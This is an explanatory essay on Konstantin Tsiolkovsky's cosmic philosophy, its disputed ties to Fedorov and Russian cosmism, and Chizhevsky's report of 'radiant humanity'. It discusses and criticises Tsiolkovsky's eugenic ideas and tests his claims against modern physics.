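# Tsiolkovsky's "radiant humanity" and Russian cosmism as a forerunner of posthuman succession

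## Who was Tsiolkovsky, and what is Russian cosmism?

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) was a Russian schoolteacher who worked out the basic mathematics of rocket spaceflight. He wrote far more philosophy than technical work. In his philosophy, living atoms pass through ever better beings while humanity remakes itself and spreads through space. His friend Alexander Chizhevsky, a biologist, later reported that Tsiolkovsky had also predicted that humans would eventually turn from matter into radiation and become a "radiant humanity". These ideas make Tsiolkovsky a possible forerunner of posthuman succession, meaning the replacement of present humans by beings who descend from them or whom they make, seen as an advance. Writers on Russian thought usually place him in Russian cosmism, a label used since about 1970 for Russian thinkers who gave humanity a task in the cosmos, such as defeating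 death or settling space.

### A teacher in Kaluga

Scarlet fever left Tsiolkovsky nearly deaf at ten or eleven. When he was sixteen, his father sent him to Moscow, where he had no school place and knew hardly anyone. In his autobiography, *Черты из моей жизни* ("Features of My Life", 1935), Tsiolkovsky recalls living on black bread and water for 90 kopecks a month and spending the rest of his allowance on books, mercury and sulphuric acid. He taught himself elementary mathematics and physics in the first year and calculus in the second.

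One night he thought he had found a way off the planet. A closed box would hold two upside-down pendulums, and the centrifugal force of their swinging weights would carry it upwards. He was too happy to sit still and walked around Moscow for an hour or two. Before he got home he saw that the box would only shake. (Forces inside a closed box cannot move its centre of mass. A rocket gets round this by throwing part of its own mass out behind.)

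He passed the teachers' examination, taught in the town of Borovsk from 1880, and moved in 1892 to Kaluga, where he lived for the rest of his life. In 1903 he published the paper he became known for, which argued mathematically that liquid-propellant rockets could reach space, and he added supplements in 1911–12 and 1914. The historian Asif Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of 'Russian Cosmism'*, calls this series the first fully coherent mathematical treatment of the subject anywhere. The Soviet government gave Tsiolkovsky an honorary pension in 1921, but academic scientists continued to ignore him, and he paid for his research and printing himself.

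He spent some of that money on publishing his philosophy. From 1914 he printed small booklets in Kaluga, beginning with *Nirvana*. Later ones included *Grief and Genius* (1916) and *Monism of the Universe* (1925), the fullest statement of his views that he published. Sixty-eight philosophical works came out in his lifetime, and a much larger number stayed in manuscript. The state never banned the booklets, but hardly anyone discussed them. Siddiqi found no published commentary on them in the Soviet media of the 1920s and 1930s.

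Tsiolkovsky wrote that the rocket was "only a way" of getting into space, a remark quoted at the start of the preface to the 2002 museum edition of *Черты из моей жизни*. His larger aim was human perfection and happiness. Michael Hagemeister, a German historian of Russian thought, argues in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* that the famous calculations grew out of the philosophy. The dates make this hard to confirm. According to Siddiqi, Tsiolkovsky set out his reasons for going to space only after the mathematics, from the mid-1910s on. But Hagemeister quotes a passage from the 1911 part of the rocket treatise in which Tsiolkovsky already promises endless progress and immortality. This shows that he had tied the rocket to his larger aim by 1911, but not that the aim drove the equations of 1903. In the same 1911 instalment, Tsiolkovsky also credits the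 novelist Jules Verne with planting the first seeds of the idea.

### Fedorov's common task

Popular histories often trace cosmism instead to the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903). He was an ascetic who gave his small salary to the poor and published nothing under his own name. Two disciples printed 480 copies of the first volume of his *Philosophy of the Common Task* in 1906 and gave them away. A second volume followed in 1913.

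Fedorov's argument starts from Christianity, which he took to be above all a religion of resurrection. If Christ raised the dead, he reasoned, Christians must do the same, bodily, with whatever science and technology they have. Death scatters the particles of a body, so people must find them and put them back together. Some particles have left the Earth, so people must travel to the Moon, the planets and the stars to recover them. The resurrected will also need somewhere to live, and Fedorov drew on Malthus, the economist of overpopulation, to argue that one planet cannot hold everyone who ever lived. Humanity would also regulate the weather and steer the Earth like a ship. One section of the book begins, "Nature—This is our enemy". Everyone would have to take part in the work, and when it was finished there would be no more births or deaths.

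Much of this sounds like Tsiolkovsky. Both men wanted humanity to leave the Earth and control nature, and both trusted science to make this possible. Fedorov also thought evolution should become conscious. The encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)* describes his hope that reason would take over the work of perfecting the world morally and spiritually. But his main aim was to resurrect everyone who had died, even if their new bodies might not look human. As Siddiqi points out, he did not look for a perfected human species in space, and he had no notion of people changing into energy. (The evidence that Tsiolkovsky had this notion is Chizhevsky's later report.)

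Tsiolkovsky saw no need to raise the dead, as Fedorov wanted to do. He held that the atoms of a dead person go on to live in other and better beings, so death is an illusion and there is nobody to raise. He also wanted inferior forms of life to die out. Their views on succession were nearly opposite, since Fedorov objected to a world in which later generations replace earlier ones and Tsiolkovsky welcomed it.

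### Did Fedorov teach Tsiolkovsky?

Between 1873 and 1876 the teenage Tsiolkovsky read in Moscow's Chertkov Library, where Fedorov worked. Later writers turned this overlap into a friendship, and then claimed that Fedorov had taught him and directed him towards space travel. Siddiqi traces the claim about space travel to a 1971 newspaper article by Viktor Shklovsky.

In the version of his autobiography printed in 1939, Tsiolkovsky says that he "met" a library employee who turned out to be Fedorov, but Siddiqi checked the pencil original and found that he says only that he "noticed" him. Siddiqi concludes that the two probably never spoke, and adds that Tsiolkovsky mentions Fedorov nowhere else in his writings, published or private. Boris Vorobyov, an early biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky well, reported in 1940 that Tsiolkovsky's family remembered him learning about Fedorov as an adult, from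 magazine articles.

The verb "noticed" is good evidence, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion. Later editions of the autobiography also use it, yet a few lines later Tsiolkovsky says that the same librarian gave him forbidden books. They add that Fedorov wanted to support him out of his own pay, as he did other poor people, but failed because the boy was too shy. Siddiqi says that the printed texts contain details missing from the pencil manuscript, and the books may be one of them. But a typescript with Tsiolkovsky's own corrections also survives, so a late addition need not be an editor's invention. It seems likely that the two had some contact at the library.

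It is much harder to believe that Fedorov taught Tsiolkovsky. Tsiolkovsky writes that he learned who Fedorov was only afterwards, which would be odd if he had been his pupil. Fedorov did not begin writing large works about his ideas until the second half of the 1870s, so in 1874 Tsiolkovsky, who was nearly deaf, would have had to hear them from Fedorov himself. Tsiolkovsky also says in his autobiography that in Moscow he kept to the exact sciences and avoided "philosophy". From those years, he instead names Dmitry Pisarev, a radical journalist he knew from print, as one of his most respected teachers.

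Claims that Tsiolkovsky was Fedorov's disciple continue. Tumarkina (2023), in *The Evolution of Death and Immortality Ideas from Russian Cosmism to Synergy*, calls him a student of Fedorov in passing, without citing a document, and then contrasts their views on death. A weaker link is easier to defend. Atlas Obscura quotes Siddiqi himself as saying that Fedorov's ideas were "in some ways deeply embedded" in Tsiolkovsky's writings from the 1910s onwards, and Siddiqi thinks it more than likely that Tsiolkovsky knew of the *Common Task*. The journalist Konstantin Altaisky claimed in the 1960s that Tsiolkovsky had told him he discovered the book about ten years after it appeared. That would be around 1916 or around 1923, depending on which volume he meant, and both dates are well after the first rocket paper. Hagemeister doubts even a looser discipleship, because Tsiolkovsky's answer to death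 is incompatible with the resurrection of persons.

### Where the ideas more likely came from

Tsiolkovsky was both a monist and a panpsychist. Monism is the view that everything is made of one kind of stuff and obeys one set of laws. Panpsychism is the view that all matter has some capacity to feel. Neither view implies the other, since a monist may think that the one stuff cannot feel, and a panpsychist may believe in several kinds of stuff that can. Tsiolkovsky wrote in old age that monism had been his principle all his life, and by it he meant a single science of matter covering the whole universe.

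The biologist Ernst Haeckel was the best-known champion of monism in German-speaking Europe, and his popular books sold widely in Russia. Tsiolkovsky owned two of them in Russian editions of 1906 and 1913, which makes Haeckel the best documented of his philosophical sources. There is less evidence that he drew on Gustav Fechner, a German physicist and psychologist who thought that plants and planets had souls. Siddiqi writes that Tsiolkovsky also owned works by Fechner, but the chapter by Hagemeister that Siddiqi cites lists only the Haeckel titles and mentions that a Russian translation of Fechner's book on life after death came out in 1915.

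Carl du Prel, a Bavarian philosopher and spiritualist who applied Darwin's natural selection to heavenly bodies, is in some ways the most interesting candidate. In a book published in 1885 and in Russian in 1895, he predicted that human history would expand into the cosmos, so that the achievements of Earth's culture could survive after the Earth froze. He also thought that a higher form of organisation might replace humans on Earth. Together these ideas outline posthuman succession, and they were in print in Russian before Tsiolkovsky's first booklet.

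Theosophy, the occult movement of Helena Blavatsky, promised a synthesis of science, religion and philosophy. Kaluga was its most important Russian centre after St Petersburg, and a theosophical press operated in the town from 1905. Some theosophists taught that a "permanent atom" passes from one incarnation to the next, a doctrine close to Tsiolkovsky's own. Hagemeister is certain that Tsiolkovsky knew their writings.

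That certainty is open to question, since Tsiolkovsky did not acknowledge the theosophists and much of the argument rests on resemblance, as does the case for Fedorov's influence. The theosophical case is still stronger, because the books were on sale in his town while he was writing and the resemblance lies in the atom doctrine at the centre of his system, where he and Fedorov differ. But it remains an inference, while there is more direct evidence for Verne, whose influence Tsiolkovsky acknowledged, and for Haeckel, whose books he owned.

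### How "Russian cosmism" became a tradition

Neither Fedorov nor Tsiolkovsky called himself a Russian cosmist, though Tsiolkovsky reportedly did call himself a "biocosmist". The term "Russian cosmism" probably first appeared in print in 1970, in an encyclopedia article by Renata Galtseva on the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. That same year Nikolai Gavryushin, a young philology graduate, spoke at the Tsiolkovsky Readings, an annual conference held in Kaluga since 1966. His paper came out in 1972 as "From the History of Russian Cosmism".

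Fedorov was not regarded as the founder of cosmism until 1978, when the literary scholar Svetlana Semenova gave him that place in an encyclopedia article. *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism* gives this date and calls the idea of Fedorov as the movement's "ancestor" an error. Semenova, whom Filosofia's *Semenova, Svetlana* describes as the most influential of the late Soviet cosmists, also co-edited a selection of his writings in 1982. The literature on cosmism grew during the 1990s, and part of it joined a nationalist search for a specifically Russian mission.

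Siddiqi and Hagemeister both call the result an invented tradition, meaning that later admirers made a movement out of real but isolated authors by treating similarities between them as evidence of influence. Vernadsky, now central to the canon, probably never heard of Fedorov. Siddiqi finds no sign that any of the active promoters of space travel in the 1920s drew on Fedorov, or that the rocket engineers among them knew Tsiolkovsky's philosophy. Two standard histories of Russian philosophy from around 1950 omit Tsiolkovsky. There were some real contacts, but too few to make a school. Chizhevsky was a close friend of Tsiolkovsky, the poet Nikolai Zabolotsky wrote to him about his booklets, and the novelist Maxim Gorky admired Fedorov and received Tsiolkovsky's brochures by post. Gavryushin later turned against the label he had helped to launch, and in 1993 called cosmism a "Trojan horse"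 for theosophists and occultists.

Defenders of cosmism's unity appeal to shared ideas. Semenova's circle pointed to control over nature, resurrection and migration into space. Gacheva (2019), in *Russian Cosmism in the ideas and the people*, still presents cosmism as an original Russian movement held together by themes such as "active evolution", the conscious steering of human development. A 2004 article, *Место русского космизма в отечественной философии в свете его критики м. хагемайстером*, answers Hagemeister's criticisms by arguing that the features he objects to show that cosmism expresses the basic aims of Russian philosophy as a whole.

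Alekseeva (2007) gives the broadest definition of cosmism in *К. Э. Циолковский*, a study of Tsiolkovsky's philosophy. She finds the unity of cosmism in its picture of the human being as an inseparable part of a whole cosmos, but concedes that nobody has settled who belongs. The usual scheme has a religious branch with Fedorov, a scientific one with Tsiolkovsky and an artistic one with the poets, and some scholars add a mystical branch for Blavatsky. Alekseeva's definition hardly distinguishes a Russian school, since she traces the same outlook to Indian Vedanta and the ancient Greeks. One formula she quotes, that cosmism sees no gulf between man and nature, is also hard to reconcile with the view of Fedorov, who called nature the enemy.

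The American scholar George Young makes a weaker claim. He writes in *Navigating Spaceship Earth* that the cosmists did not regard themselves as a coherent school, and that their common themes are visible only in retrospect. Siddiqi could accept nearly all of that. In this sense, "Russian cosmism" is a convenient name for thinkers with similar ideas. A shared theme is not evidence that one of them borrowed from another, so evidence of what Tsiolkovsky believed has to come from his own writing.

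## What did Tsiolkovsky's published philosophy claim?

Tsiolkovsky held that every atom can feel and never dies, and that almost all its future lives will be happy. He set this out in *Monism of the Universe* (1925, revised 1931), each edition of which ran to two thousand copies. He developed the doctrine in three more booklets, *The Will of the Universe* (1928), *The Animal of Space* (1929) and *Scientific Ethics* (1930). He complained that many readers had missed the main point of *Monism*, and wrote two supplements to explain it. *Theorems of Life* stayed in typescript until about 2001 and appeared in English in 2015, and *The Wandering of Atoms* is undated.

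### The argument in six steps

1. All matter can feel. People, dogs, fish, bacteria, molecules and hydrogen atoms form a chain without an obvious break, and Tsiolkovsky saw no point on it where feeling could begin. One creature might feel a trillion times more weakly than another, but never exactly nothing.
2. The smallest particle of matter never perishes. An animal is a union of such particles, and its death only breaks up the union. Tsiolkovsky called the particle the "primordial citizen" of the universe and sometimes a spirit, so "atom-spirit" is a convenient name for it.
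3. An atom in rock, water or air notices no time. A night of deep sleep seems to last a second, and a faint seems even shorter. Dead matter has no sense of time at all.
4. The atom's lives therefore join into one unbroken experience, because the gaps between them do not register.
5. Advanced beings have made nearly all life in the universe happy. They matured early on a few lucky planets, spread to others, and replaced the suffering creatures there with their own offspring.
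6. Every atom can therefore expect happiness. Tsiolkovsky wrote in *Monism* that "death ends all suffering and gives, subjectively, immediate happiness".

In *The Wandering of Atoms*, Tsiolkovsky illustrates the argument by following a single atom. If it enters a human brain, it may stay there for months or only a few seconds. He compares it to the membrane of a gramophone, which stays the same whether it reproduces barking, singing or the words of the Buddha. The brain's activity shakes the atom, and the atom feels this as life. Because the brain also stores the person's memories and expectations, the atom immediately seems to remember a childhood it never had and to dread a death that will probably happen after it has left.

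Then the atom leaves the body and ends up in a rock. It may also spend time in a plant, which Tsiolkovsky thought was close to not existing. He cites "mathematical calculations", which he does not show, to claim that several hundred million years will pass before it enters an animal again. By that time only useful plants and the higher descendants of today's people will live on Earth, so the next brain it enters will belong to one of these descendants. If the Earth has meanwhile fallen into the Sun, the atom will reach some other inhabited planet, and the extra delay will not matter to it because it will not feel it.

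### Do the steps hold?

Tsiolkovsky distinguished feeling from responsiveness. In *Konstantin E. Tsiolkovsky Monism of the Universe* (2021), the blogger plawiuk's translation of extracts from the 1931 *Monism*, he notes that all bodies respond to their surroundings, for instance by changing volume with temperature, and adds that "we think" every particle can feel as well. But an iron bar's expansion in heat doesn't show that the iron likes or dislikes the heat. The chain of creatures is a better argument, but a gradual series can still start from no feeling at all. For example, one water molecule is not a liquid, though nobody can name the exact number of molecules at which a liquid begins.

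The chain argument also conflicts with the claim that dead matter notices no time. Tsiolkovsky insists that feeling never falls to zero, but he counts the atom's time in a rock as zero. If the atom feels something very faint there for a billion years, that faint existence makes up almost its whole history and separates its happy lives. If it feels nothing, then some matter does not feel. *The Wandering of Atoms* describes the atom in a rock both ways, as feeling something too faint to notice and as completely asleep.

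He never settled which particle was the immortal one, either. In *Scientific Ethics* he provisionally picks an atom of "ether" (the thin medium that many physicists had believed carried light) and calls it indivisible. But in the same booklet he argues that matter has been growing more complex for an infinite time, so every known atom must have parts. In *Citizens of the Universe* (1933) he asks whether a truly indivisible particle exists and answers, "Hardly so." If every particle can be divided, there is no smallest one whose experience could continue through all its lives. M. N. Belgorodsky, who wrote the preface to a 1991 collection of Tsiolkovsky's booklets, similarly objects that replacing the chemical atom with the ether atom only shifts the problem to another particle.

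The claim about happy beings on other planets depends on a statistical argument. Tsiolkovsky says that at any moment the Earth has about one baby who is one second old, 3,600 who are up to an hour old and 31 million who are up to a year old. He expects the ages of planets to follow the same pattern. Human history has lasted 10,000 years, perhaps a hundred-millionth of the time still ahead, so the Earth is like a newborn and nearly all other inhabited planets are older. This inference is reasonable if planets form at a steady rate and their inhabitants survive, but a civilisation's age does not make it kind or happy. Tsiolkovsky assumed that reason always leads to the same goal, and he had no observations of other planets' inhabitants to test this.

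Even if he was right about them, his premises do not support his statement in *Scientific Ethics* that "you" cannot arise in an unhappy animal. He allowed that roughly one planet in a billion goes through an age of suffering, as the Earth does. If lives divide in the same ratio, an atom's chance of avoiding every miserable life over *n* lives is (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ. That chance falls to a half after about 700 million lives, and to zero over the endless series that Tsiolkovsky promised. His premises do support the claim that miserable lives make up a tiny share of the total.

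The next life is a more immediate problem, because an atom that has just left a body could be in a hungry cow within a year or two. Tsiolkovsky knew this, since in *Theorems of Life* he describes how the matter of a corpse passes into bacteria, then into grass, and from grass into animals and people. The wait of several hundred million years might make sense for an atom picked at random from the whole mass of the Earth, most of which is nowhere near anything alive.

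### Why should an atom be the person?

Even a happy atom would be little comfort to readers unless its future were also theirs. Tsiolkovsky's main argument that it is theirs is a thought experiment in *Scientific Ethics*. In it, you are Ivanov, and someone builds a second Ivanov from other matter, identical to you down to the smallest detail. When the second Ivanov is in pain, you feel nothing. Tsiolkovsky concludes that feeling must belong to the matter, since the two Ivanovs have the same form but don't share feelings. After death the same matter may become Vasiliev, and on his view it will still be "you" who feels.

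The experiment does not prove that the subject follows the matter, because two separate brains running at the same time would have separate pains whatever they were made of, just as two identical clocks can show different times. To prove it, Tsiolkovsky would need a case in which the matter moves while the brain's activity stays where it is. Ordinary metabolism is such a case, and it counts against his claim. He says that the body replaces its atoms hundreds of times during a life, so Ivanov at fifty shares almost no matter with Ivanov at twenty. Yet the older Ivanov remembers being twenty, and everybody treats him as the same man.

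In *Theorems of Life*, Tsiolkovsky calls the sense of living in one body from birth to death an illusion. He describes memory as a part of the brain that past events have shaped, where each new atom that arrives "remembers" what other atoms lived through. He offers this as a consolation, because the atoms now in your body will have left before you die. He also calls it an illusion that a body contains only one being. He compares the atoms in a brain to an audience so absorbed in a play that they forget their own lives. Because the brain gives one set of orders, the atoms together take themselves for a single person, much as the French king thought he was the state.

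This is consistent, but it leaves little of Ivanov to be immortal. His memories, character and plans belong to the arrangement of the brain, which death destroys. What lasts is a particle that was in his head for a while and took no part in running it. In the manuscript *New Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky describes this remainder as an "I" without properties. He denied that his atom was a monad, the simple mind-like substance of the philosopher Leibniz, because Leibniz gave monads the complex powers of a brain. Tsiolkovsky compared the atom to a brick, which is only a brick whether it lies in a rubbish heap or in a palace. Belgorodsky objects that whenever Tsiolkovsky writes "we shall be incarnated", he gives the atom features of a person again. The objection is a good one, because a reader looks forward to the next life only because of that "we".

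The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky raised this difficulty in a letter to Tsiolkovsky in January 1932. He wrote that the atoms of his body might go on to better organisms, but their particular combination would never return, and so neither would he. The immortality of matter did not satisfy his wish to survive as an individual. Tsiolkovsky evidently felt himself to be a state made up of atoms, while readers like Zabolotsky could not help feeling single and indivisible.

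Zabolotsky had asked why the superhuman should count as him. Tsiolkovsky comes closest to answering in a passage of *The Wandering of Atoms*, which does not mention Zabolotsky. He grants that a person's knowledge and present soul will be lost, and says that after death you will not continue your "wretched life" but begin the great new life of a superhuman. "But that is even better!" he adds. This may be a good reason to prefer the superhuman's life to one's own, but it does not explain why the superhuman would be the same person.

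In a manuscript written in May 1935, a few months before his death, Tsiolkovsky asked whether his "comforting conclusions" were quite correct and whether some part of a person's nervous life might remain after death. He decided that science could not accept that any part remains, because people would then remember countless earlier lives, which no memory could hold. The manuscript appears in the English selection *The Cosmic Philosophy* (2024).

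### The successors

Tsiolkovsky expected the people of the future to be a different species. In *Monism* he predicts that the population will reach a limit, after which only its quality will change, as artificial selection replaces natural selection. According to *The Animal of Space*, the brain could grow to two or three times its present size under Earth's gravity, and larger still in weak gravity. Since large heads make birth difficult, babies would leave the womb early and finish developing in an artificial environment. Lungs would take in air at one end and release it at the other, because breathing in and out through the same opening is wasteful. The methods for making these changes would include training, selective breeding and surgery.

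The most extreme of these beings would live in open space and feed on sunlight. Its transparent skin would let in light but keep all matter in. Chlorophyll under the skin would use the light to turn carbon dioxide and other wastes in the blood back into oxygen and food. The being would consume these and produce the same wastes again, so its mass would never change. Tsiolkovsky compares it to a sealed glass ball containing soil, plants and small animals, which could keep going for as long as the Sun shone on it. The creature would begin life in an egg and grow up breathing and eating in the ordinary way. Later it would lose its lungs, sweat glands and digestive organs, much as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly.

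The closed cycle breaks no law of physics, because light carries energy in and heat carries it out, but a human-sized creature would struggle to collect enough light. Near the Earth, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, and crops typically store around one per cent of the light that falls on them. A resting human uses 80 to 100 watts. At that efficiency, the creature would need six or seven square metres of green skin facing the Sun, more than three times an adult's total skin area. It would need less if it had better chlorophyll, lived closer to its star or hardly moved. Tsiolkovsky was sure that older planets had already produced such beings, and in *Monism* he predicts that they will prevail.

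Tsiolkovsky also believed in a much older kind of being, made of lighter matter. He reasoned that if matter has been growing denser and more complex for an infinite time, there must have been earlier ages when it was far lighter, with their own suns, planets and intelligent animals. Some of these beings may still exist, as bacteria still exist alongside humans. They would be almost bodiless compared with us, and we would seem like spirits to the dense creatures of the distant future. Tsiolkovsky puts "bodiless" in quotation marks throughout *Scientific Ethics* and insists that all these beings consist of matter.

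These "ethereal" beings are survivors from the past, so they are humanity's successors only in a loose sense. A human body might break down so thoroughly after death that its particles joined one of them, although Tsiolkovsky thought the particles were much more likely to return in dense animals like us. He does not describe a project in which humanity turns itself into ethereal beings. He believed in them partly because of personal experience. In *The Will of the Universe* he reports that he had twice witnessed the action of unknown intelligent forces, the second time on 31 May 1928. In *The Animal of Space* he admits that without such experiences it would make no sense to let his imagination go so far.

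### The gardener's ethics

Tsiolkovsky derived his ethics from the atom's self-interest. He reasoned that an atom may end up in any creature, so a suffering creature anywhere is a danger to it, and only a universe without suffering is safe. In *Scientific Ethics* he calls this the purest selfishness, and he thought it led to the same conduct as love for everything that feels.

Tsiolkovsky concluded that creatures who suffer should cease to exist. In his account, the most advanced species on a maturing planet looks after the others, satisfies their harmless desires and prevents them from having offspring. Once it can travel to other planets, it painlessly destroys the life there, including bacteria, slugs and, on some worlds, animals as advanced as reptiles, and settles its own kind in their place. He compared this to a gardener who clears a plot of useless plants and keeps only the best vegetables.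 He regarded this work as the main moral activity of perfect beings.

The perfect beings leave a few planets, including Earth, to develop by themselves, because new and better forms of life may arise there and make up for decline elsewhere. They watch over these planets and sometimes step in. If they expect a planet to produce nothing but pain, they painlessly destroy everything on it.

Tsiolkovsky wanted humans to follow the same ethics by gradually getting rid of animals, then of "criminal elements", and eventually of all "imperfect beings" among themselves. He was less consistent about plants. *Scientific Ethics* exempts them because they do not noticeably suffer, *The Wandering of Atoms* keeps only the useful ones, and in 1935 he expected today's plants to vanish along with today's animals and people.

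His eugenics required a ranking of human lives. In the manuscript *Evaluation of People* (1934), he ranks people by value and puts persecuted geniuses who leave no children, such as Giordano Bruno, at the top. In a 1918 passage, he applies the atom argument to race. He did not want to live again among peoples he considered inferior, and he inferred that the interest of every atom required those peoples to die out too.

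The atom argument makes this conclusion too easy to reach. It treats a person as a place where an atom might land, so all that matters is whether the place is pleasant. The person's own wishes, such as to have children or to go on living, do not count in themselves. Since death, on this view, leads at once to happiness, the argument also gives no reason against painlessly killing anyone whose life is less than perfect. Tsiolkovsky saw part of the problem in 1935, when he found it "unpleasant" that those who start imperialist wars should receive the same happy future as Galileo and Copernicus.

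Gavryushin, who had helped introduce the term "Russian cosmism", attacked this philosophy in 1992 as a mythology of technocracy. Hagemeister has also criticised the plan to clear away imperfect life. Sympathetic scholars such as Vadim Kaziutinsky have defended Tsiolkovsky, whose booklets offer some support for their case. In them he rules out revenge and punishment, wants freedom of speech and assembly for working people, and gives everyone a right to land or work. He allows force only against those who use it, but he counts owners of capital among them and would restrict their reproduction. In 1935 he asked himself whether replacing the life of other planets was cruel, and answered that without it animals would go on tearing each other apart for millions of years.

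That answer shows that he cared about suffering, but it covers only creatures whose lives are mostly agony, not a person whom somebody else has ranked as imperfect and who would like to have a family. Belgorodsky also argues that Tsiolkovsky's ethical errors belong to an age that taught class morality, but he then weakens this defence by pointing out that the mystical poet Daniil Andreev lived through even worse years and held all life sacred. The defence also covers only part of what Tsiolkovsky wrote. Class does matter in *Scientific Ethics* when it discusses the owners of capital, but Tsiolkovsky derives the removal of imperfect beings from the interests of the atom.

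## Where does "radiant humanity" come from, and what does it say?

The most advanced beings in Tsiolkovsky's booklets feed on sunlight, but they are still made of matter. The idea of people turning into light comes from Chizhevsky's *The Theory of Cosmic Eras* (1977), his account of a conversation with Tsiolkovsky that he dated to 1932, when Tsiolkovsky was 75 and Chizhevsky 35. Chizhevsky wrote the account in the early 1960s and died in 1964. His widow, Nina Chizhevskaya, gave it to the popular science magazine *Khimiya i Zhizn* ("Chemistry and Life"), which printed it in the first issue of 1977.

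### The friend who wrote it down

According to Alekseeva, Chizhevsky met Tsiolkovsky in Kaluga in 1914. Storozhuk (2017), in *Идеи А. Л. Чижевского в современном естествознании* ("Chizhevsky's Ideas in Modern Natural Science"), lists Chizhevsky's main scientific interests as the effects of cosmic radiation on living things, the ionisation of air and the cycles of the Sun. Chizhevsky also believed that solar activity influenced human history, and he wrote poetry about matter and the cosmos. In December 1935, three months after Tsiolkovsky's death, *Pravda* attacked Chizhevsky as an enemy under the mask of a scientist.

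Chizhevsky also wrote original philosophy, and Zvonova (2015), in a dissertation on his view of human beings, complains that readers long took him for a mere follower of Tsiolkovsky. The philosophical work he was proudest of, now lost, explained the evolution of forms through the theory of electrons. Hagemeister counts him among several Soviet researchers who looked for a hidden, all-powerful nervous or cosmic radiation. So he had been thinking about matter and radiation for decades before he wrote the conversation down.

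It was one of many such pieces. A 1995 volume contains 27 of his essays on Tsiolkovsky. The conversation about cosmic eras appeared again in a 1999 collection, and Hagemeister warns that this version differs substantially from the 1977 one. In the passage Hagemeister quotes from the later version, the energy that humans become has a "cosmic and telepathic" consciousness. In the English translation of the 1977 text, that consciousness is only cosmic. The 1977 editors marked cuts in at least four places, so the later version may restore what they removed.

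### From "why?" to radiation

Chizhevsky says he found Tsiolkovsky wondering why anything exists. Tsiolkovsky's first answer was that nature had taken billions of years to produce a brain that could ask this question, so nature must need thought.

He then put the average density of matter at no more than 10⁻²⁵ grams per cubic centimetre in the Galaxy, and 10⁻³⁸ in a region with a radius of a million parsecs (about 3.3 million light years). Matter therefore takes up almost none of space. He reasoned that anything so scarce must be accidental and temporary, because large quantities sooner or later absorb small ones. Matter would either reach the end of its lifetime or turn into radiant energy.

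The next step used Einstein's formula E = mc², which gives the energy (E) equivalent to a mass (m), where c is the speed of light. Under this formula energy can also become matter, but Tsiolkovsky supposedly expected that in the last era of the cosmos matter would change into radiation and not change back. Scientists would then write an arrow over the equals sign. By that time superhumans would know what matter had been for, so they would no longer need it and would turn themselves into radiation. Humanity would become "a single idea" filling all of space. Tsiolkovsky admitted he could not say what it would think about after that.

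The argument from scarcity is weak, and Tsiolkovsky does not apply it consistently. In the same conversation he remarks that the universe contains far more rock than thought. If scarcity makes a thing accidental, thought must be even more accidental than matter, yet he concludes that nature needs it. Scarce things can also last, as gold does not decay even though it makes up only a few billionths of the Earth's crust. His figure of 10⁻³⁸ is also some forty million times too low. Astronomers now put the average density of ordinary matter in the universe at about 4 × 10⁻³¹ grams per cubic centimetre.

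### The four eras

Chizhevsky reports that Tsiolkovsky divided humanity's existence in the cosmos into four eras:

1. The era of birth, which would begin in a few decades and last several billion years.
2. The era of formation, when humanity spreads through the cosmos, lasting hundreds of billions of years.
3. The era of flourishing, probably also hundreds of billions of years.
4. The terminal era, tens of billions of years, in which humanity fully answers the question "why?" and decides to become radiation.

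After many billions of years the radiation turns back into matter. New suns and planets form under better laws, and a more perfect human appears, who eventually becomes radiation too. One of the later humans has a mind as far above ours as ours is above a single-celled organism. The cycle repeats until mind knows everything. It then no longer needs separate individuals or a material world, and it passes into a higher state of radiation that will "know everything and desire nothing".

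The four eras add up to roughly a trillion years (10¹²). But Chizhevsky says that when he got home that day, he noted the length as 10¹⁹ years, ten million times more. (The online English translation drops the superscript and prints "1019".) In the conversation, Tsiolkovsky says "a billion billion years", or 10¹⁸. Ignoring the time spent as radiation, these longer totals fit the eras only if the whole sequence repeats about a million times for 10¹⁸ years, or ten million for 10¹⁹. Few readers would assume that many repetitions, but repetition is part of the theory, since Tsiolkovsky speaks of many cosmic births and deaths.

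Chizhevsky records no explanation of how one cycle would pass its knowledge to the next. If that knowledge were lost, each new humanity would have to start from nothing, and even ten million attempts would not bring humanity closer to knowing everything.

Chizhevsky's account is also inconsistent about whether radiation can turn back into matter. In his own summary he calls the change to radiation "irreversible", but in the speech he attributes to Tsiolkovsky, radiation becomes matter again after every cycle. Perhaps only the very last change was meant to be irreversible, although Chizhevsky places the irreversible change in the terminal era, which every cycle has. He may have misunderstood Tsiolkovsky, as he himself allows, or mixed in an idea of his own.

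### Could people become light?

The idea that matter could turn entirely into radiation was respectable in 1932. The British astronomer James Jeans had argued in popular books that stars shine by destroying their own matter in this way. Tsiolkovsky knew of Jeans, since he disputed Jeans's theory of how the solar system formed.

Later physics makes the change look much harder. Protons and neutrons, which account for nearly all the mass of a human body, are particles called baryons. In every reaction physicists have observed, the number of baryons minus the number of antibaryons stays the same. Light contains no baryons, so a proton cannot simply become light, even though E = mc² gives the energy this would release. When hydrogen fuses into helium in the Sun, the number of baryons doesn't change, and only about 0.7 per cent of the mass becomes energy.

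A 70-kilogram person could turn almost completely into radiation by meeting 70 kilograms of antimatter. But the universe seems to contain very little antimatter, and making more produces an equal amount of new matter. Some theories predict that protons decay. Physicists have searched for the most likely forms of this decay and found none, which puts the average lifetime above about 10³⁴ years for those forms. At most one proton in a quadrillion would therefore decay in these ways during the 10¹⁹ years of Chizhevsky's note. Black holes offer another possible route, because in theory they slowly evaporate, mostly into light and other particles with little or no mass. One with the mass of the Sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years.

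Even if future people solved this problem, they would still have to think. Brains and computers work because their parts change one another's state, but two rays of light in empty space pass through each other almost without effect. Physicists at CERN first found direct evidence of photons (particles of light) scattering off each other in the 2010s, and they needed the extreme electric fields around lead nuclei travelling at nearly the speed of light. Engineers build devices that compute with light, but these rely on glass, crystals or some other material to make one beam affect another. A mind of pure radiation would have no such material and nothing to hold it together, since light keeps travelling away unless matter or gravity bends it back.

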